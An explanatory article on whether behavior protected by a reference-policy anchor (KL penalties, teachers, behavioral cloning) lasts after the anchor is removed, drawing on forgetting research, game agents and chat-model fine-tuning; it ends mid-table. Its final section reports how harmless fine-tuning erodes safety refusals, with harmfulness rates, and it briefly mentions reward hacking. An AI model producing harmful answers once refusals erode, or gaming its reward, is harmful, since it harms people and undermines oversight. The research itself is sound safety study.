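# Does behavior shaped by a reference policy survive once the anchor is removed?

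## What a reference policy is, and three ways to take it away

Developers train most AI language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then learns from example answers how an assistant responds. It then often goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and a numerical score, the reward, determines which become more likely. Each stage can damage what the model learned in earlier ones, so developers often keep the model close to an earlier version of itself during training. Researchers in several branches of AI, from game-playing agents to chat assistants, ask whether the protected behavior lasts once this constraint is removed.

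Researchers call both the model in training and the earlier version policies. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability in a given situation. If an assistant refuses a certain request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, those probabilities are its policy for that request. The *reference policy* is a fixed model that training compares the current model against. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a separate model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. The reference is usually the assistant as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage that trains it on example answers. That model already writes fluently, follows instructions and favors reasonable responses, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the reference as carrying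 these traits.

An *anchor* is anything in training that pulls the model towards the reference. It can be a penalty, a teacher model, or old training material mixed in with the new. OpenAI used old material when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and kept some of the original text prediction going because performance on older language tasks had slipped (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

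### Penalties and teachers

A penalty needs a measure of how far the new policy has moved, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over responses y,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The sum is zero when P and Q are identical. The order of the distributions matters because P supplies the weights. Suppose the reference answers a greeting with "Hello" half the time and "Good morning" half the time, and the new policy says "Hello" 99% of the time. With the new policy first, the divergence is about 0.64, and it can't exceed 0.69 even if the new policy stops saying "Good morning". With the reference first, it is about 1.61, and it grows without limit as the new policy's probability of saying "Good morning" approaches zero. Lambert calls the version with the new policy first *reverse KL* and the other *forward KL*. Reinforcement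 learning normally uses reverse KL, while supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimizing forward KL from the training examples.

The *KL penalty* subtracts this divergence from the reward. Training then aims to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

or in words, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The number β sets the price of moving away. No program sums over every possible response; it samples one from the model in training and compares the log-probabilities that the two models give it. If the new model gives a response a probability of 10% and the reference gave it 1%, the difference is log 10, about 2.3, which at β = 0.1 costs 0.23 units of reward.

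Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for adopting responses that the reference rarely gave, but penalizes it very little for dropping responses that the reference gave often. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of instability in reinforcement learning, argues that a model can therefore collapse onto a few "shortcut" responses with little penalty, as long as the reference also gave them occasionally. In its experiments, even a β of 0.1 led to a short improvement and then instability, while at β = 1 the penalty restrained all deviations alike. So a model can lose some of the reference's responses while the anchor is still fully in place.

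In *distillation*, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. After the words "The capital of France is", a teacher might give "Paris" 95% and spread the rest over other continuations, and the student learns all of these probabilities, not just the top word. In the older form, the text comes from the teacher or a fixed collection, so the student never trains on its own mistakes. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token (a word or piece of a word). A common grade is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's. If the teacher gives a token 40% and the student gives it 10%, the grade is about +1.4, and training makes the token more likely.

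Lambert connects this to DAgger, an older imitation learning algorithm in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the action it should have taken. A driving program trained only on recordings of a good driver, for example, has no examples of steering back from the kerb, because the good driver never drifts towards it. If the program errs at a rate ε per step, its total loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL², since one error leads to situations where further errors are likely. Expert correction in the situations the learner actually reaches can reduce that to εL. Lambert treats these bounds as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee. Still, a student corrected in this way has practiced recovering from its own errors, which is some reason to hope that it can cope after the teacher is removed.

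### The optimum under a penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and the derivation that Lambert gives is short. The reward and the KL term are both averages over responses from the same policy, so they combine into one average, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]). The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it sums over all responses to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing it by Z repairs that, and the quantity to minimize becomes the KL divergence between π and the repaired distribution, minus the constant log Z. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

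$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), and the results are scaled to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as a belief update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A response with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, though the probability of a long response can be extremely small.

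Take the assistant that refuses a request 99% of the time, and train it with a new reward. If the reward is indifferent between refusing and complying, both probabilities get the same multiplier, the multiplier cancels, and the optimum stays at 99% refusal for any β above zero. If complying earns 1 and refusing earns 0, the outcome depends very strongly on β:

| β | Multiplier for complying, exp(1/β) | Compliance at the optimum | Refusal if the reward is indifferent |
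|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99% |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out a closed formula for rewards of 0 and 1, which puts the even split between refusal and compliance at β ≈ 0.22. The formula also shows that the KL divergence can't exceed log 100, about 4.6, which the policy reaches when it gives up refusal altogether. At β = 0.1 that is a penalty of 0.46 units of reward, while complying every time instead of one time in a hundred gains 0.99, so the penalty is too small to preserve refusal. The protection a given β offers also depends on how often the reference complies. If the reference had complied 10% of the time instead of 1%, β = 0.2 would give about 94% compliance instead of the 60% in the table.

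While the penalty is on, the optimum preserves a behavior if the new reward doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, whether the behavior survives depends on how the reward gained by changing it compares with the penalty. Dymetman points out that at β = 0 the objective no longer includes the base model, so it doesn't determine which policy to choose when several earn the top reward. With a reward that doesn't depend on refusal, the optimum is still 99% refusal when β is one millionth, but when β is zero, every refusal rate from 0% to 100% is equally good. What the model does then depends on the path training takes, which the formula doesn't describe.

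### What happens in a real network

Even with the penalty on, training may not reach the optimum. Dymetman demonstrated this with an example small enough to compute exactly. The model generates three symbols from an alphabet of three, so there are 27 possible sequences. Nine of these are valid, meaning that their first and last symbols match, and they earn a reward of 1. The model conditions each symbol only on the one before it, so it cannot represent the true optimum. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one sequence. The six valid sequences with a different middle symbol, which together make up about half of the base model's valid output, got almost no probability. Conditioning on both earlier symbols removed the limitation, but training from the base model still collapsed when β was small. The example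 illustrates a mechanism but does not show how badly it affects large language models.

A comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) supports the same conclusion at a more realistic scale. One procedure keeps β fixed and periodically replaces the reference with the current model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so the optimum after i rounds is the same as with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. (In the refusal example with β = 0.2, compliance would be 60% after one round and 99.6% after two.) The other procedure keeps the original reference and lowers the penalty to β/i directly. If each round converges, the two procedures should in theory give the same result at every round. In the experiments, lowering β worked better than leaving both β and the reference unchanged, but not as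 well as replacing the reference, apparently because the updated reference kept the model near the region where the previous round had gone well.

The larger difficulty is that the formula treats each response to each request as a quantity that training can adjust separately. A neural network uses one set of parameters, or weights, for everything, so changing them to improve one behavior can disturb another that the training data never covered.

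The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported in 1989 that learning something new could wipe out what a network already knew, an effect now called *catastrophic forgetting* or catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes one of their experiments. A small network learned the 17 sums that involve adding one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve adding two, with no further practice on the ones. Within one to five passes, its accuracy on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

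French attributes forgetting to the network's shared weights, which also let it generalize to cases it has not seen. Learning a task means finding weights that work for it. Learning another task means moving to new weights, which may not work for the old one. French describes "weight cliffs" between the two, where even a small change in the weights destroys earlier learning.

Early evidence suggested that prior knowledge reduces forgetting. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a workshop summary by French, reports Phil Hetherington's result that networks first trained on a large body of similar material showed almost no interference when they later learned new items. But *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, finds that deep networks still tend to forget catastrophically when they train on something new. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken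 refusals in chat models, despite their enormous prior training. The KL divergence between a model before and after new training predicts fairly well how much it forgets.

### Three kinds of removal

"Removing the anchor" can mean several things, and an answer for one of them need not carry over to the others.

Developers can drop the penalty while continuing to train for the same goal. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, to turn questions into database queries, with β set to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero from then on. In a comparison run with no penalty, entropy (a measure of how varied the model's output is) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then leveled off. The run with the early penalty avoided that collapse and kept improving well past the point where the other stalled. An anchor can apparently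 help early in training and then be removed. However, *ReToolSQL* measures variety and accuracy on the task during training, so its results don't show whether any older behavior of the reference survived.

Replacing the reference also removes the anchor, but more slowly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a KL penalty throughout a long run but periodically swaps the reference for a recent snapshot of the model, because the KL term otherwise comes to dominate and learning stalls. After enough swaps, little ties the model to where it began, even though the penalty is still applied.

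A new training run can also ignore the reference. For example, a company might fine-tune a finished chat model on its own customer letters, with no term in the objective to preserve how the model used to respond to dangerous requests or anything else outside the letters. McCloskey and Cohen's experiment with sums had this design, as does most fine-tuning that customers do. Unlike the new reward in the table above, which worked against refusal, the new goal here may be unrelated to refusal, but training on it can still damage refusal because both depend on the same weights.

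Some systems also change while in use. An assistant may keep learning from its users' ratings after release, or carry notes from one conversation into the next, so that its behavior shifts even if its weights don't change. There may be no separate training run to examine and no single moment when the anchor was removed.

Very few experiments actually remove an anchor. Most compare a run that has an anchor with one that never had it. Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, whose developers left out the KL penalty, partly because a reward based on checking answers is harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. Comparing such models with penalized ones can show what an anchor does while it is present, but not whether its effects last after it is removed. Suppose an unanchored run ends with 20% refusals and an anchored run with 95%. Once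 the penalty is removed, the anchored model might keep most of that lead or fall to 20% within a few hundred steps. To find out, someone has to train with the anchor, remove it, continue training and keep measuring.

### Three measures of survival

*Retention* is how much of a behavior remains after further training, compared with the model before that training. The result depends on the threshold for counting a behavior as retained. The early studies that French reviews counted a pattern as forgotten unless every output of the network was within 0.5 of the correct value, so a network that was nearly right scored the same as one that had lost everything.

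How quickly a behavior disappears is separate from how much of it remains. In the addition experiment, most of the loss came within the first five passes, but a single test at the fifteenth would have shown zero without showing when the loss happened. Two chat models might each refuse 40% of the time after fine-tuning, even though one dropped to that rate in ten steps and leveled off while the other is still falling after a thousand. Their retention is equal at that point, but the second model's refusal rate is more likely to fall further with more training.

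The remaining measure is how quickly the model can relearn what it lost. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a nineteenth-century memory researcher, called the time saved in relearning "savings", and Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg applied the idea to neural networks. They found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often recover it after very little retraining, so it still held the knowledge in some form even though it no longer produced it. According to French, later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting can be reversed so quickly. Measuring savings requires knowing how long the original learning took.

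French describes a study of rats that shows how much savings can depend on the order of training. The rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds after, then 40 again. They took as long to switch back as they had taken to learn the 8-second interval, which suggests that they retained nothing from the first lesson. Other rats learned both intervals together at the start. After a long period with food only at 40 seconds, they quickly relearned the 8-second interval and then quickly switched back to 40.

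## Game-playing agents trained with and without a teacher

Games and simulated robots make forgetting fairly easy to measure because researchers can place an agent at any point in a task and count how often it succeeds from there. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues did this with two games, NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, and a simulated robot arm in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024). In each case, they further trained a policy that already had some skill, either by plain reinforcement learning or with an anchor to that starting policy.

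NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run, so players have to learn general habits rather than a route. The starting policy had learned from 115 billion recorded moves to imitate AutoAscend, a hand-written program that was the best NetHack bot at the time. This policy scored about 5,200 points. Plain reinforcement learning on the game's score should have improved on this, but the agent ended up scoring lower than a network that started from random weights.

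| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only (the starting policy) | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | 776 |
| Plain reinforcement learning from the starting policy | 647 |
| The same, with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| The same, with behavioral cloning | 7,610 |
| The same, with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Elastic weight consolidation adds a cost for changing the network's weights, with a higher cost for weights that matter more to the old behavior. Behavioral cloning and kickstarting compare what the two policies do. If π\* is the starting policy, π_θ the policy in training and s a situation in the game, the added losses are

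$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big]\qquad L_{\mathrm{KS}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

Both losses use forward KL and differ only in where the situations come from. Behavioral cloning uses a stored collection, B, of situations from the starting policy's own training, while kickstarting uses situations the agent currently encounters. Elsewhere, "behavioral cloning" usually means plain imitation of recorded actions.

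None of these runs removed an anchor partway through. The comparison is also imperfect because the anchored NetHack runs omitted a bonus for varied play that reinforcement learning normally includes. But a gap between 647 and 10,588 is hard to attribute to that omission.

### Two ways to forget

Wołczyk and colleagues divide each task into near situations, which the agent meets at the start, and far ones, which it reaches only after getting through the near ones. Until the agent reaches the far situations, how it would act in them doesn't affect its reward. This is like the refusal example when refusing doesn't affect the reward and β is zero.

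A two-parameter agent illustrates the resulting forgetting. It walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its probability of stepping right is σ(w·o + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the observation o is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. The agent first learns only the return trip. It can do this through w, by learning to go left when carrying the apple, or through b, by learning to go left regardless. When c is small, it learns mostly through b. Training on the outward trip then has to reverse b, and the agent forgets how to return. It forgets more when the apple is farther away, because it rarely gets to practice the return.

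In a *state coverage gap*, the starting policy is good in the far situations but has never trained on the near ones. One test used Montezuma's Revenge, a game of trap-filled rooms with few rewards. The starting policy had trained only from Room 7 onward and now had to play from Room 1. Under plain reinforcement learning, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching that room again, but never returned to its original level. With behavioral cloning or elastic weight consolidation, the success rate stayed close to that level throughout. Behavioral cloning also prevented most of the loss in repeats of the test with other starting rooms, except Room 14.

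The robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The starting policy always completed the last two stages and never the first two. With plain reinforcement learning, the arm lost the bolt and wall skills while it was still learning to hammer and push, and overall it did no better than when trained from random weights. With behavioral cloning, it completed all four stages 80% of the time. Performance stayed good with only 100 stored examples instead of the usual 10,000, although the initial drop was larger.

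The order of the stages was crucial. When the familiar stages came first, the arm lost none of its old skills under plain reinforcement learning and did about as well as in the anchored runs. It practiced those skills from the start, so the reward preserved them without an anchor.

In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the starting policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that is good at every part of the task. In NetHack, for example, the expert AutoAscend regularly gets deep into the dungeon, but small errors kept its imitator mostly on the first level. While reinforcement learning trained the agent to avoid those errors, its play on the deeper levels got worse. So a policy trained on every part of a task can still lose some of what it learned because it rarely gets far enough to use it.

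### Relearned skills can be different skills

The arm eventually relearned the wall stage under plain reinforcement learning. To find out whether the old skill had come back, Wołczyk and colleagues recorded the starting policy's movements on that stage and measured how probable they were under the policy in training. After 100,000 steps, some of the old movements were still very probable, but the success rate had already fallen to zero. After 500,000 steps, all of them had become improbable. Later the success rate rose again, but the probabilities never returned to their original values, so the agent had found another way to do the task.

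The network's internal activity followed a similar pattern. As the arm relearned the old stages, activity in the early layers moved back toward that of the starting policy, but activity in the later layers did not.

A test that counts successes would show a skill lost and then recovered, but the agent had learned a new one. The arm was also slow to regain the lost stages, so there was little sign of the "savings" that Hetherington and Seidenberg found in older networks. That may depend on the design of the network. In networks with three layers instead of four, success on the old stages also fell to zero but came back fairly quickly.

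### Which situations an anchor covers

Kickstarting gave the best result in NetHack but failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task. Both outcomes arise because it applies the anchor only in the situations the agent currently encounters. All of AutoAscend's games begin on the first level, so the policy trained to imitate AutoAscend already plays reasonably well there, and holding the agent to that policy does little harm. As the agent reaches deeper levels, the anchor begins to apply there too.

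In the robot task, the arm initially spends all its time on stages that the starting policy never trained on. Kickstarting therefore pushes the arm towards whatever movements a bolt-pulling policy makes in front of a nail. It also doesn't preserve the bolt-pulling skill, because the arm doesn't reach that stage. Behavioral cloning avoids both problems. Its stored situations come only from the familiar stages, so the arm can learn hammering while it keeps practicing the rest.

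Some of the deeper levels in NetHack contain Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that earns no immediate points but unlocks valuable equipment. Wołczyk and colleagues started agents from 200 saved games at this puzzle and found that kickstarting struggled to preserve the skill, while behavioral cloning kept training agents on it using the expert's games. Kickstarting still had the higher overall score. Part of the Sokoban difference may come from the strength of the anchors, since the weight on behavioral cloning stayed at 2, while the weight on kickstarting started at 0.5 and halved about every 35,000 updates.

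More recent work on robots shows how an anchor can weaken when its data changes. In offline-to-online learning, an agent first learns from a fixed set of recordings and then improves through practice. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that developers often keep the offline stage's requirement that the agent stay close to the actions in its data. Since the practice data comes from the starting policy and its successors, this should keep the agent close to its earlier behavior even if nobody stores the starting policy.

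In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found that this hold can be very weak. Their agents have a prior, which learns what actions are plausible by imitating recordings, and a critic, which estimates how well each action will turn out. In the simplest design, the prior proposes several actions and the critic picks one. If the prior keeps imitating when the recordings are no longer available, it imitates the agent's own recent actions, so it can't hold the agent to its starting behavior. Success then collapsed across seven simulated domains. Freezing the prior prevented the collapse, but making the imitation term ten times stronger or weaker didn't. On a task with two cubes, final success after a million steps of practice was 85% if imitation stopped immediately and 40% if it never stopped. On a task in which a four-legged robot plays soccer, the figures were 71%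 and 19%.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* also tests removing the anchor. In one of the algorithms, a separate network chooses the actions, and a penalty keeps it close to the frozen prior. When Islam and colleagues dropped this penalty, so that the acting network trained only on the critic's estimates, success fell to zero. The penalty had been the acting network's only way to learn from the prior. The removal also came when the agent had only just begun to practice, so the result provides little evidence about removing an anchor after the agent has become competent.

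Large robot models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, don't always need an explicit anchor to keep their old skills. *VLA-OPD* (2026) trained such a model on new tasks and tested it on four others. Fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations brought success on the held-out object tasks close to zero, while reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation largely preserved it. The robot experiment in *RL's Razor* (2025) also used reinforcement learning with no explicit KL penalty. These results seem at odds with the collapse in NetHack, but Wołczyk and colleagues did not study models with more than a billion parameters, and in their tasks the agent had to learn new skills before it reached the situations that called for its old ones. The robot studies compare training methods and don't test what happens when an anchor is removed.

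### Fading the teacher out

Kickstarting began as a way to speed up training with a teacher that was meant to be temporary. In *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on 30 tasks in a 3D world, including mazes, foraging and laser tag, and used it as the teacher for a larger network that started from random weights. They added a term λ·H(π_T ‖ π_S) to the student's loss, computed on the student's own trajectories. H is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that the student can't affect, and the weight λ sets the teacher's influence.

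They tried constant weights, weights that fell linearly to zero, and weights set automatically by population-based training. This method runs several agents in parallel, and the weaker ones periodically copy the network and settings of stronger ones. The scores below are percentages of human performance, capped at 100 for each task and averaged over the 30 tasks. The teacher's final score was 39.7.

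| Weight on the teacher's term | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 40.0 | 51.5 |
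| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Set automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

With a constant weight, the student quickly reached the teacher's level and stayed there. The straight-line schedules removed the teacher entirely. In the runs where the weight reached zero after a billion frames, the student trained without a teacher for the remaining nine billion, and its score rose from about 41 to about 60. It finished 7 to 9 points ahead of the network that never had a teacher, so it still benefited from the early help long after that help ended. Under the automatic method, the weight was almost negligible after two billion frames, but the score still rose from 42.4 at that point to 56.9.

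This is good evidence that a skill can outlast its anchor, but the reward favored the same skills the teacher had taught, so training kept reinforcing them. Nobody measured whether the student still acted like the teacher, and unrewarded habits may have disappeared. Population-based training could also hide failures, because an agent that lost its skills would soon be replaced by a copy of a better one. This applies even to the runs with fixed schedules, where population-based training still set the learning rate.

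The Minecraft agent VPT depended on skills that earned no reward at first. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate human players from about 70,000 hours of online video, then fine-tuned it on videos of the early game. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train it toward a hard goal, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with rewards for each item along the way, from logs and planks to iron and diamonds. The videos had shown people smelting iron, for example, but the agent could get no reward for smelting until it had learned all the steps before it.

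To protect such skills, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty with the pretrained policy as the first argument. They found that a high weight kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one failed to protect the skills. So they started the weight at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 training rounds, which brought it down to about 0.027. As the penalty weakened, the agent learned to make an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collect diamonds in almost 20% and make the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

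Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 of the 1.4 million episodes. The agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already get before reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues think it probably lost the later skills while it practiced these four, which is the same mechanism as in NetHack. But they inferred the loss from the lack of progress and did not test the skills directly.

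The ablation has other weaknesses. Each result comes from a single run. The run without a penalty also used a learning rate about seven times lower, the best of five tried, because at the standard rate it didn't even learn to collect logs. The penalty also replaced the usual bonus for random exploration with a pull towards what human players do, so the agent without it may simply have explored badly. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robotics paper, cites this experiment as a case of training collapse after the anchor's removal. But the run never had a penalty during reinforcement learning, and the original report describes a stall rather than a collapse. The main VPT run didn't remove its anchor either, since the penalty's weight never reached zero.

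### Choosing when to let go

The plateau under a permanent teacher has since reappeared in language-model agents. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do household tasks in a text world, shop on a simulated website and carry out science experiments. The teacher was a smaller model already trained on the task. They set the teacher's weight to 1 minus the ratio of the student's success rate to the teacher's, and removed the teacher permanently once the student matched its success rate. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, this method reached an average success rate of 64.8%. The student reached 53.0% with no teacher and 39.1% with a constant teacher, slightly below the teacher's own 40.9%.

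In a separate test, Huang and colleagues trained students of increasing ability for 15 steps each, with and without the teacher. The teacher helped less as the students' ability approached its own, and it held back students that were better than it.

They also compared schedules that did not depend on the student's progress. A teacher weight that fell steadily to zero over the first 80 of 150 updates averaged 63.5% on the three main tests, while a full weight that dropped abruptly to zero after update 80 averaged 57.2%. However, the abrupt schedule also kept the teacher at full strength for longer, and a schedule that faded to zero within 20 updates did better than both, at 68.3%. The comparison therefore does not show that sudden removal does damage.

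A clean test of removing the anchor requires runs that share the same history until the removal. In *RELAY*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a small language model learning to answer medical questions. Its teacher was a frozen copy of the initial model that could also read the grading criteria. After 200 steps with the teacher, they split training into four branches and followed each for almost 200 more steps. The gains below are in points on a 100-point scale, relative to the average shortly before the split.

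| After step 200 | Gain by steps 360–390 |
|---|---|
| Teacher removed | 5.06 |
| Teacher's weight cut from 0.01 to 0.003 | 4.11 |
| Teacher replaced by a copy of the current model | 3.76 |
| Teacher kept unchanged | 2.88 |

The branches stayed within 0.8 points of each other for the first 60 steps, and the branch without the teacher pulled ahead only after that. The model didn't need the teacher to keep its gains. However, each branch was run only once, and all of them kept a KL penalty to the initial model, so removing the teacher removed only one of the model's two anchors.

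The teacher's effect on the variety of the model's output lasted less well than its effect on scores. Training with the teacher had kept the output more varied than reinforcement learning alone did. Zheng and colleagues removed the teacher at step 140, 171 or 200 in different runs. By steps 281–300, entropy, a measure of this variety, was between 0.32 and 0.42 in those runs, compared with 0.60 where the teacher stayed. It was still higher than in a model trained without the teacher, but it had fallen a long way while the scores, which the reward supported, kept rising.

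## Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data

In most of the game experiments, the agents eventually needed the skills that the anchor protected, and the reward then helped maintain them. Fine-tuning usually doesn't reinforce a chat model's refusals in this way, because ordinary fine-tuning data, such as a company's customer letters, contains nothing to refuse.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the chat models Llama-2-7b-Chat, from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, with no anchor to the models' earlier behavior. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is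 the share that got a 5.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday text instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Training made only one pass through each collection, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. More passes through the data did not always weaken them further, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Refusals weakened unevenly across categories, and were consistently among the weaker ones for malware, economic harm, fraud and political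 campaigning.

People can also remove a model's refusals on purpose, with far less data, but that is a different problem from losing them by accident.

Qi and colleagues also tried a simple anchor, mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 such examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Even the best of these mixes undid less than half of the increase in harmfulness that fine-tuning had caused.

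### Losses in newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used the same 330 requests to test two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started from the released chat models and from versions with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca. Some runs updated all the model's weights. Others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models answered harmfully.

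| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
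| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Extra safety training reduced the initial rate of harmful responses to zero, but it didn't reliably make refusals last longer. The Llama version with 256 extra examples was safer than the released model before fine-tuning but less safe afterward, so a perfect initial score is a poor predictor of whether refusals will last.

These losses are much larger than those of 2023, probably in part because of the training settings. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times as high as in the earlier Llama runs, smaller batches and five passes through the data. Training all the weights on 100 examples also cut the released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, barely above the 25% it would get by guessing, so it had lost most of its measured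 general ability as well as its refusals. The loss of refusals is easier to separate from the loss of general ability in Qwen, whose MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples while its harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

A gentler test gave results closer to the original ones. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned four models with LoRA for a single pass through Dolly. Their harmfulness score, a percentage where lower is better, rose from 0 to 21.4 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 1.4 to about 25 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0 to 24.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B, the newest of the four, ended at 10.7. These results give no clear sign that refusals have become sturdier across generations, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

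### Which examples do the damage

How much refusals weaken depends partly on how closely the new data resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared the two datasets using the model's internal representations. High similarity weakened refusals considerably, while low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%. This fits French's explanation of forgetting through shared weights. A developer could use this when choosing the original safety data, but only with some idea of what customers will later train on.

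Another factor is the size of an example's gradient, or how much training on the example would change the model's weights. The gradient is large when the model's own answer would be very different from the one in the example. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the 15,000 examples in Dolly by gradient size and fine-tuned models on different fifths of the ranking (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026). The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers.

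| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 3,000 with the largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
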